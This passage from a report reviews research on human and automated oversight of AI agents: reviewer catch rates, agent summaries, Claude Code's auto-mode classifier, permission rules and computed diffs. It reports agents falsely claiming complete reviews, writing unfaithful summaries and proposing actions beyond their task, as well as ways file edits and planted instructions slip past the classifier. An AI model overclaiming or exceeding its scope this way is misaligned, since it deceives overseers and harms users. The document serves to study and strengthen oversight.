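Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. They left the other 43 defects in the work they handed in, which gives an unsafe approval rate of 61%.

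One task involved adding up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose this, and neither did a sensible test of cancelled charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it at once, because the balance should have been zero. In the cost-of-checking formula, many participants incurred c for a check whose d was close to zero.

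Participants also didn't realise how little their checks had established. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal very little about whether they had missed a defect.

In the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do some extra checking, but the checks they chose were more often relevant, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Nearly all of them were already checking, so telling reviewers to check more would not address the problem.

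Programming skill also helped. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These groups are small, and success also varied widely by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### A better display of the agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies to try to build a display that shows people where to look, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an existing agent whose display listed its steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

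The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the format. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, though a sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step. Some pointed to the evidence they were shown.

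For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Every participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
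| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper doesn't list the second row directly, but its averages imply it. The new display didn't help people catch any more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. When people caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one.

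With so few participants, the increase in confidence could be anything from negligible to very large. A plausible cause is that the researchers based the marks beside each requirement on the agent's own record, so when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick. The display made the agent's mistakes easier to find, but also made them look like confirmed successes. This result doesn't rule out displays built from source evidence, which Hossain and colleagues included in their comparison of four interfaces.

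### How seldom people notice

Everyone in those experiments knew their job was to judge the agent's work. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were trying to get something done. Its 303 participants each completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or booking travel. Every task had been tampered with so that the agent would mislead its user. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

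Of the people who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious. Only 2.7% of people with the opening notice and 17.2% of those with the alert could explain what was wrong.

Interruptions worked best where checking was easy. For a web search, the share of people who noticed rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert, and for a cover letter it rose from 6.3% to 40%. Travel bookings and emails took more effort to verify, and the rate for those tasks reached only 15%. This is what we would expect if the effort of checking is what deters people, because they still have to check for themselves after an alert makes them suspicious.

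Alerts also reassured some people who still missed the problem. Many who missed it reported trusting the agent more afterwards, and one said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". People who had rated themselves good at spotting AI problems were no more likely than others to notice one.

The paper reports its group sizes inconsistently, describing the three groups as roughly equal in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 people in another. Every task contained a deception, so the study can't show how often the same warnings would make people suspicious of sound work. People can also notice something odd and still approve the action, so these rates aren't directly comparable with unsafe approval rates.

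### Asking the model to explain more

An obvious way to fix a poor summary is to ask the agent for a better one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They told agents to review a set of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 68% of 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents left at least one file entirely unread.

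Agents disclosed the gap in only 20% of the incomplete reviews. They falsely claimed full coverage in another 53% and didn't disclose that anything was missing in the remaining 28%. More capable models from the same company were no more honest about incomplete reviews. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% when they had opened every file.

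The researchers designed these tasks partly to bring out the behaviour, so the rates will be lower in much ordinary work. Even so, asking directly for the limits of a review often failed to produce them.

A longer explanation can also make checking less likely. It takes more time to read, and if it sounds thorough, the reviewer thinks an error is less likely. For example, an agent asked to elaborate on the billing change might write that it had "standardised several settings for consistency with current practice", which is more reassuring than "tidied" but no more informative.

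Reviewers do better when they ask the agent for something they can verify. If they ask it to "list every setting that changed, with its old and new values", anyone can compare the answer with the file in seconds. That is easier to check than the argument they get by asking it to "explain why this is safe". Asking what the agent assumed can also help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants liked seeing a list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors.

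Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, while all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers can usually believe an agent that says it didn't run the tests, and should ask for the log when it says they all passed.

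Challenging a specific claim can also work. One user in Yang and colleagues' study asked why a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, and the agent recounted and found 10. But the researchers had selected cases in which the agent admitted its error, and models sometimes argue back instead. The user also has to notice something worth challenging. A general request to check the work is much weaker. It was one of the generic checks that brought many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants no closer to the defect.

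A separate model that can read the logs is a more promising checker than the agent that wrote the summary. Yang and colleagues gave one model, GPT-6 Astra, the same reports and logs under two sets of instructions. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when they simply asked whether it could find any, and 87%, with fewer false alarms, when they had it look for the specific kinds of error they had identified. They labelled the test reports themselves, which may have favoured their method.

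If another model checks the claims, it may accept too many of them. In a sample of 99 claims, the smaller model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used as a judge rated 67% as supported by the logs, while a person reading the same logs found support for only 36%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were unsupported.

Even an accurate checker of this kind judges only the claims a summary makes. If the billing summary were just "Raised the timeout to 30 seconds", the checker would confirm that the agent had raised the timeout, and the change to storage access would still go unmentioned.

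## Deciding which actions to put before a person

A reviewer can carefully examine only a limited number of requests a day, so whoever builds an approval step has to decide which actions a reviewer should examine and what should happen to the others.

### Sorting the agent's actions

The first step is to list the effects the agent can have, such as changing who can read stored files, deleting records or emailing a customer. A list of its tools is too coarse, because the same tool can make a trivial change or a disastrous one. The billing agent used one file-editing tool both to raise the timeout and to make storage public, so a rule that allowed "editing files" would have let both changes through.

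The builder then judges each effect by how easy it is to reverse, how many people and systems it reaches, and how much harm a mistake would do. Reversing a setting doesn't always reverse its effects. Someone can make storage private again in seconds, but can't recall invoices that strangers have downloaded.

The software can forbid actions that the agent never needs and allow those that are easy to undo and stay within the agent's own workspace. A person should see necessary actions that are hard to reverse, reach outsiders or could cost a lot. An automated check can handle most of the rest. The billing agent's actions could be sorted as follows.

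| Action | Easy to reverse? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and settings | Nothing to reverse | None | Very low | Allow |
| Edit code on a separate copy | Yes | Agent's workspace | Low | Allow |
| Run tests on invented data | Yes | Test system | Low | Allow |
| Change the live timeout or log level | Yes | All customers | Moderate | Automated check |
| Install a software package | Usually | The billing service | Moderate | Automated check |
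| Refund up to $50 | With difficulty | One customer | Low | Automated check |
| Refund more than $50 | With difficulty | One customer | Moderate to high | Person |
| Change who can read stored files | No, once someone copies them | Possibly anyone online | High | Person |
| Delete invoices | Only from a backup | Customers, accountants | High | Person |
| Email all customers | No | All customers | High | Person |
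| Turn off the log of the agent's actions | No | Anyone who investigates later | High | Forbid |
| Send access keys outside the company | No | Outsiders | Very high | Forbid |

The rows marked "Person" are critical changes, meaning those that a written rule marks as needing individual attention. Software should be able to test the rule, so it should say something like "any change to who can read stored files" rather than "anything risky". Actions whose effects the software can't work out in advance, such as running a downloaded script, should also go to a person unless the team forbids them.

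People will disagree about borderline cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 coding actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. Real colleagues may agree more or less than these personas did. But if a team decides such cases together in writing, at least each reviewer doesn't have to decide them alone in the middle of other work.

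### Attention as a budget

Sending more actions to a person costs time and can make the person less careful. A builder can compare policies by adding up what each is likely to cost:

expected cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm) + review time

A miss is a harmful action that runs, either because the software didn't send it for review or because the reviewer approved it. A false alarm here is a harmless action that the reviewer or the software stops.

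Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one of them is harmful. Reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, which are roughly the rates for Anthropic's paid testers. If the harmful action is equally likely to come at any point in the day, asking about all 200 catches it

(50 ÷ 200) × 17% + (150 ÷ 200) × 5% = 8%

of the time. Now suppose a filter passes only 10 actions to the reviewer, and these include the harmful one 90% of the time. The reviewer then catches it

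90% × 17% ≈ 15%

of the time. The filter nearly doubles the catch rate, but the harmful action still runs on about 85 days out of 100. Even a perfect filter would raise the rate only to 17%, because the reviewer would still approve most of the harmful actions that reached the screen.

The sudden drop from 17% to 5% is a simplification, since attention probably falls gradually. The 17% may also be too low for a filtered queue. Roughly one request in ten there would be harmful, instead of one in 200, and people usually find targets more often when targets are more common.

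Cutting the number of requests helps only if the filter includes the harmful action often enough. If the software picked 50 of the 200 actions at random, the harmful one would be among them a quarter of the time, and the reviewer would catch it on about 4% of days, compared with about 8% when asked about all 200. At these catch rates, a filter that sends 50 requests or fewer must include the harmful action more than about 47% of the time (8 ÷ 17) to do better than asking about everything.

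To estimate the time lost under each policy, assume that the harmful action takes ten hours to repair, each review takes 30 seconds, and wrongly stopping a harmless action wastes five minutes. Assume also that the reviewer approves every harmless action.

| Policy | Harmful action stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Review time | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 600 minutes |
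| Ask about all 200 | 8% | 0 | 100 minutes | 652 minutes |
| Ask about the 10 flagged actions | 15% | 0 | 5 minutes | 513 minutes |
| Block the 10 flagged actions | 90% | About 9 | 0 | 105 minutes |

Asking about every action takes more time than asking about none, because 100 minutes of reviewing saves an average of only 48 minutes of repairs. It would save time overall if the harmful action took more than about 21 hours to repair. Blocking the actions that the filter finds loses the least time here, because the reviewer would approve most of the harmful ones. The comparison changes when wrongly stopping an action has serious consequences, or when only a person can tell whether the action is wanted, as with a large refund.

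Turan builds fatigue into a similar calculation. In this simulation, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With *C* set to 25, the reviewer reaches the floor at the 65th request. The smallest share of dangerous actions, 42%, got through when the software sent the reviewer 64% of all actions, compared with 57% when it sent everything. A reviewer with more stamina (*C* = 50) did best when sent 72% of all actions.

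The simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning. The simulation is more useful as a warning about how to set a filter. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best-scoring policy sent the reviewer almost everything.

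### When to ask during a long task

In a task with many steps, the timing of requests matters as well as their number. An agent that asks only at the end may have built everything on an early mistake, while one that asks at every step saves its user little work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of when to ask as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* They watched eight people supervise agents. Typically, a person checked the result, searched from the beginning for the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

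Their model estimates how long each of these stages takes and places checks to minimize the expected total time. The main input is the chance that the agent gets each step right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Checking less often means fewer interruptions but more steps to search and redo when something goes wrong.

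One of their examples has five steps. The agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right, 90% for the third and 85% for each of the last two. Once the user has verified the first step, the model places checks after the second, third and fifth steps, but not the fourth.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, scheduled checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Almost all of the savings came on tasks where the error occurred early. Checks reduced the time by about 29% on those tasks and about 2% when the error came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

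The model counts only the time lost to a mistake, which assumes that the agent can redo the action. That works for a shopping cart but not for an email sent to the wrong person. The model also schedules fewer checks as agents become more accurate, even if the rare mistakes that remain are catastrophic. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks on high-stakes actions to future work. Until someone tests a method that combines the two, a sensible arrangement is for the agent to stop for approval at every critical change and follow a schedule like theirs for the routine steps in between.

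### Automated review in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of an automated check. Anthropic says recent versions start in this mode by default in interactive terminal sessions and in the code editor VS Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that this default now applies on every plan, with exceptions such as sessions that run without a user present.

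In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code allows tools that only read or search to run without a check. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those edits later. A second model, the classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking, and considers an action more carefully only if the first pass flags it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

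The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, because the agent might persuade it by claiming that the user had already agreed. Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions. A person who reads only an agent's summary sees the prose but not the calls. When Anthropic let the classifier read the prose and results, it did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the prose and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

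Persuasion may be less of a danger when the reviewing model can see the evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Half the recommendations were wrong, and the models could always see a customer review that exposed the error. They caught more than 99% of the errors, however thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. But longer accounts from the assistant led some models to reject more of the correct recommendations. In the worst case, the share rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude models in the study barely changed. Claude Code's classifier has less evidence to judge from, because it doesn't see tool results.

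In Anthropic's August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands and the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's would have raised the rate to just 89.6%.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but real mistakes are often harder to judge. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17%. With so few actions, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, which would be about one a day for an agent taking 200 actions a day. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to the agent overwriting the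 project's history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier a category of actions that it should never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. The classifier also checks whether a destination is public or private before code leaves the computer, and checks what a command would discard before running one that could delete unsaved work. It missed 12% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% after Anthropic made changes in response to them.

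Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode. Among Anthropic's flagged sessions, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. The tester study doesn't contradict this, because its participants weren't looking after a system they knew.

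### When nobody has stated the limits

If all edits inside a project were allowed, the classifier wouldn't examine the billing agent's edit that makes storage public, because the settings file is part of the project. If the agent later ran a command to put the new settings into use, the classifier might examine that command.

Agents do take this route in tests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the limits of the job unclear. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits, which the classifier didn't check. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, and the classifier missed 70% of those it did examine. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were much more ambiguous by design.

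*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same tasks to find out why automated checks miss so much. It tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the task's limits. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved.

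For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule that made them excessive appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so it seems harsh to blame a checker for not applying it. Switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating which files or systems the agent could touch, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents also behaved better, proposing no actions outside the limits in 384 new runs with the added sentence.

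These sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a user's own instructions often won't be. Even so, the results suggest that one of the best things to put before a person is a question about the agent's limits, asked before the work begins. A user can answer "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" in seconds, and the answer, which the checker doesn't know, can settle whether dozens of later actions are allowed. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often an agent would need to ask.

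A checker may disregard limits even when they are stated. With the added sentence, Codex's checker still approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A checker should treat lack of permission as enough reason to stop an action, however small the likely damage.

### Rules that users write in advance

Software can also enforce a person's limits as standing rules. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that forbid an action, allow it, or always require approval, and the classifier judges most of what the rules leave open. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, an "ask" rule produces a prompt even in that mode. Such rules need careful wording, since a rule requiring approval for any command that starts with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't apply if the agent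 puts an option between "git" and "push".

In August 2026, Yan tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action. In another, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the remaining ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

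| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They also blocked less than the automated-review group, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

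Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 because the participant approved them when prompted and only 15 because of an "allow" rule. The clearest example is private data, which none of the assigned work required. Participants could have chosen "never" without interfering with that work, but only 10 of the 35 did, and 23 chose "ask".

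Yan's data don't show why this group approved more when prompted. Some of the most cautious choices were "never" rules, which blocked actions before a prompt appeared. This would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts, but it can't account for the 20-point gap, which includes the blocked actions. Participants may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, but the study didn't test this.

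In the automated-review group, the model showed participants every overreaching action and filtered out eight routine prompts, but they blocked no more overreach than people who saw all 18 prompts. The session was probably too short to tire anyone much, so the filter had little fatigue to prevent. Showing people fewer requests also won't stop them from approving a lounge pass if they don't object to buying it.

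The comparison is weaker because Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group. In the original random sample, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample had written rules. The day was scripted, and nobody's money or data was at risk.

Some of the "overreach" was also welcome. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about the call to the airport approved it. Excluding that call, participants approved 32% of overreaching actions when asked about every action, and 61% of those that reached a prompt when they wrote rules. The call therefore doesn't explain the difference, though some participants may have been just as happy with the travel insurance.

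Yan suggests that the software could propose narrower rules based on what a user keeps approving. Someone who has approved several messages to one colleague might agree to let the agent message that colleague without asking, but still want to review messages to new recipients. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a system to predict whether users would share a piece of data. Using answers from 205 people, it was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. But people in the study often granted too much or too little access, and a system trained on their choices can learn those mistakes.

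### Overly broad standing permissions

People tired of prompts tend to write very broad rules. According to Anthropic, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command as of June 2026. Another 43% had allowed programs such as Python or Node to run without approval. Those rules are also broad, because these programs run whatever code the agent gives them, including code that deletes a database. The share of users who had written a rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

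Auto mode suspends rules this broad, so the classifier checks the commands they would have let through. It keeps narrower rules, such as permission to run a particular test command. Anthropic warns that these can still let through a destructive option that the rule's writer didn't anticipate, and offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay. The broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode, so anyone who switches back to manual approval for a sensitive job should delete them first.

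## Computing the diff with ordinary code

When a builder decides that a person should see an action, the request has to show what the action will change. Code, rather than the model, should supply every fact that can be computed from the real action or the state it affects. For the billing change, these facts are the name of every edited setting and its old and new values. The model can still explain why it made an edit, since no file records that, but the request should label the explanation as the agent's own.

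Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in software that summarises industrial shift logs. In the first prototype, a model wrote the whole summary. Every output was well-formed, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers then checked each field of the summary and found that more than half held values already in the log. They had ordinary code copy those values and used the model only for judgments, such as how to classify an event. If the model returned its own version of a copied value, the software kept the original and recorded the discrepancy.

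The share of complete summaries rose to 47%, then to 100% after further fixes. The engineers used only 15 invented logs, so the 100% may not hold for real ones. The copied values are more dependable because the way the code is written makes them accurate.

Several of those fixes dealt with empty sections by having the software record what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Approval requests need this too, because a blank list of deletions could mean either that the action deletes nothing or that the comparison failed.

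A second model asked to read the action and describe it could still leave out an edit, although it wouldn't necessarily share the agent's mistaken assumptions and would probably catch some omissions. Making its output repeatable doesn't solve this, since it could leave out the storage change every time. Code that loops over every setting can skip one only if it has a bug, and a programmer can look for that bug by changing each setting in turn and checking that it appears in the output. The same test on a model would only give an estimate of how often it omits something. A second model is better used to compare the agent's summary with the computed list.

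### The procedure

The same six steps work for most kinds of action:

1. Save the current state, such as the file, the database rows or the list of people with access.
2. Obtain the proposed state. For a file, apply the edit to a copy. For a remote system, request a dry run, in which the system processes the action as usual but doesn't keep the result.
3. Put both states in a standard form, so that spacing or the order of settings doesn't register as a change.
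4. Compare them and list everything that the action adds, removes or alters.
5. Apply the written rules that mark critical changes.
6. Show every change with its old and new values.

If any of the first four steps fails, the software should label the action uninspectable. It shouldn't quietly substitute the model's summary, because the reviewer couldn't tell a list computed by the software from one written by the model. The software may need to group a long list on the screen, but it shouldn't drop anything from it.

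### Comparing files line by line

Programmers usually compare files with a program called diff. Hunt and McIlroy's *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* describes it as reporting a minimal list of line changes. Diff looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of lines that appears in both files in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Any line of the old file outside this sequence is a deletion, and any line of the new file outside it is an addition.

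Let aᵢ be line *i* of the old file and bⱼ be line *j* of the new one. L(i, j) is the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* old lines and the first *j* new lines:

L(i, j) = 0, if i = 0 or j = 0

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if aᵢ = bⱼ

L(i, j) = max(L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1)), otherwise

If the last lines of the two files match, the program adds one to the best result for the lines before them. If they differ, at least one of them isn't part of the match, so the program leaves out each in turn and keeps the better result. It fills in a table of these values, starting from empty files, then works back from the last cell to find which lines matched. For files of *m* and *n* lines with L(m, n) matched lines, the diff contains m − L(m, n) deletions and n − L(m, n) additions.

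Filling in the whole table would take 100 million steps for two files of 10,000 lines each. Hunt and McIlroy's program avoids most of that work. On real files, its running time grew roughly with the sum of the two lengths, though in the worst case it grows with their product.

Two files can have several longest common subsequences, so a minimal diff isn't always unique. Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code, offers a choice of diff algorithms. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) compared two of them, Myers and Histogram, and found cases where their diffs differed in the number of changes, the order of the changes, and which lines were marked as added or deleted. Both diffs correctly turn the old file into the new one, but a builder should still use one algorithm with fixed settings so that the same two files always produce the same request.

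The shortest diff may not be the clearest. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (2024) gives an example in which neither the Myers nor the Histogram algorithm can produce the diff that is easiest to understand.

### The billing change, line by line and by key

Here is the billing service's settings file before the agent's edits:

```
service: billing
timeout_seconds: 10
retries: 3
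log_level: debug
storage:
  bucket: billing-files
  access: private
```

And here is the version the agent proposes:

```
service: billing
timeout_seconds: 30
retries: 3
log_level: info
storage:
  bucket: billing-files
  access: public
```

Each version has seven lines, and four of them match in order, so L(7, 7) = 4. The diff therefore has three deletions, marked with a minus sign, and three additions, marked with a plus:

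```
  service: billing
- timeout_seconds: 10
+ timeout_seconds: 30
  retries: 3
- log_level: debug
+ log_level: info
  storage:
    bucket: billing-files
-   access: private
+   access: public
```

This is already far better than "tidied the settings file". But suppose the agent's tidying had gone further, and it had also sorted the settings alphabetically and put quotation marks around the text values:

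```
log_level: "info"
retries: 3
service: "billing"
storage:
  access: "public"
  bucket: "billing-files"
timeout_seconds: 30
```

The service would behave the same with either proposed version. But in this one, only two lines, "retries: 3" and "storage:", match the original, so the line diff has five deletions and five additions. The reviewer has to pair them up and work out that two of the five pairs differ only in punctuation. If an agent reformatted a file of 300 settings this way, the change to storage access would be one line among several hundred.

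*Spork* (2022), which presents a tool for merging versions of Java programs, traces many needless merge conflicts to the same mismatch between lines of text and the structure they represent. For a settings file, the remedy is to parse both versions, meaning to read them as the service would, and compare the values by key. Each setting gets a full path, such as storage.access. For every path *k* that occurs in either version, the software reports

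(k, before(k), after(k)) whenever before(k) ≠ after(k)

and uses "absent" as the value if a version doesn't contain the path. The order of the file no longer matters, nor do the quotation marks.

| Path | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| log_level | debug | info | Changed |
| retries | 3 | 3 | Same |
| service | billing | billing | Same |
| storage.access | private | public | Changed |
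| storage.bucket | billing-files | billing-files | Same |
| timeout_seconds | 10 | 30 | Changed |

The software then applies the written rules. In this case one is enough: any change to a path that ends in "access" is critical. The output is

```
6 settings compared, 3 changed, 1 critical

CRITICAL   storage.access     private -> public
           log_level          debug   -> info
           timeout_seconds    10      -> 30
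```

No model wrote any of this, and the output is the same for both of the agent's versions.

The rule also marks a change from public to private, which is usually safe. A narrower rule would need a ranking of the values by openness, and would fail when someone introduced a new value such as "partners". Changes to storage access are rare enough that the broader rule would add few prompts.

Comparing by key has its own pitfalls. If the agent had deleted the access line, the effect would depend on the service's default, so the software should fill in default values before it compares. It should also use the same parser as the service. When a file contains the same key twice, many parsers keep the last value, so a person might read "private" near the top while the service uses "public" from further down. The standard form must not sort lists whose order matters, such as firewall rules.

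Parsing also discards comments. An agent could delete a warning against making this storage public, and the comparison by key would show no change. The line diff should therefore remain available, with a note if the text changed in ways the comparison doesn't cover.

Program code has no simple list of keys to compare. Tools can compare its parsed structure instead, but *Spork* notes that existing ones discard formatting when they merge files and can become very slow on large merges. Line diffs remain the practical choice for most code. They show exactly which lines changed, but the reviewer still has to work out what the new code does.

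### Cloud infrastructure

HashiCorp's tool Terraform creates and changes cloud servers, databases and storage to match a written configuration. It can produce a plan before it changes anything. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the configuration, and proposes actions to make the two match. Users can skip the reading step to save time, but the plan may then be incomplete or wrong.

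An approval step should use Terraform's machine-readable plan. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that the plan lists the actions for each object and its values before and after. Replacing an object appears as a "delete" and a "create", in either order, so a rule that searches for "delete" finds every object that Terraform will remove. This rule is useful for flagging critical changes because editing a setting that the cloud provider can't alter in place may cause Terraform to replace an entire database. The plan usually identifies the setting that forced the replacement.

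Some values don't exist until the change happens. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* gives the example of an object that needs the ID of another object that Terraform hasn't created yet. The plan displays such a value as "(known after apply)". In the machine-readable version, the "after" values omit it, and a separate field, "after_unknown", marks it as unknown. A builder who compares only "before" with "after" would mistake an unknown value for a deleted one. The request should show the value as unknown. If it belongs to a critical setting, such as the identity of an account that will gain access, the change should count as critical.

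The plan also marks sensitive values, so the screen can show that a password will change without revealing it. But the saved plan file contains the password in plain text, so the approval software must protect that file.

Terraform separately lists drift, which means differences between the real infrastructure and Terraform's last saved record of it. If a colleague fixed something by hand last night, the agent's plan may undo the fix, and the reviewer can notice this from the drift list.

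Plans can also list updates that never happen, as HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes. This can happen when Terraform can't read some data until it carries out the plan, so it marks everything that depends on that data as possibly changing. If a team's plans regularly contain such updates, the team should fix the configuration that causes them, or reviewers will learn to skim the list.

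### Kubernetes dry runs

Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of servers, shows why a dry run should reach the real system. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that Kubernetes' older, local dry run never contacted the server, so it missed whatever the server would do to the request. The server fills in default values, connected programs called webhooks may overwrite some requested values, and merging the request with the existing object can have surprising results. A server-side dry run goes through all of these stages and returns the finished object without storing it.

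Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020) describes the command "kubectl diff", which fetches the live object, sends the proposed change as a dry run, and compares the dry run's result with the live object. The command includes the live object's version number in the dry-run request to make sure that the dry run uses the same version it fetched.

The developers had also tried other comparisons, including some that used the last applied configuration file, but concluded that comparing the live state with the future state was the most relevant because it describes exactly what will change. The same comparison suits the billing service, because comparing two files will give the wrong "before" values if someone has changed the service's live settings since the file was last saved.

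A dry run is harmless only if every program that handles the request treats it as a dry run. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the server refuses a dry run if it involves a webhook that hasn't declared support for dry runs. Other systems should do the same, since having no preview is much better than having one that makes real changes. The server also leaves generated names and IDs blank, because the real run would produce different ones.

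### Databases

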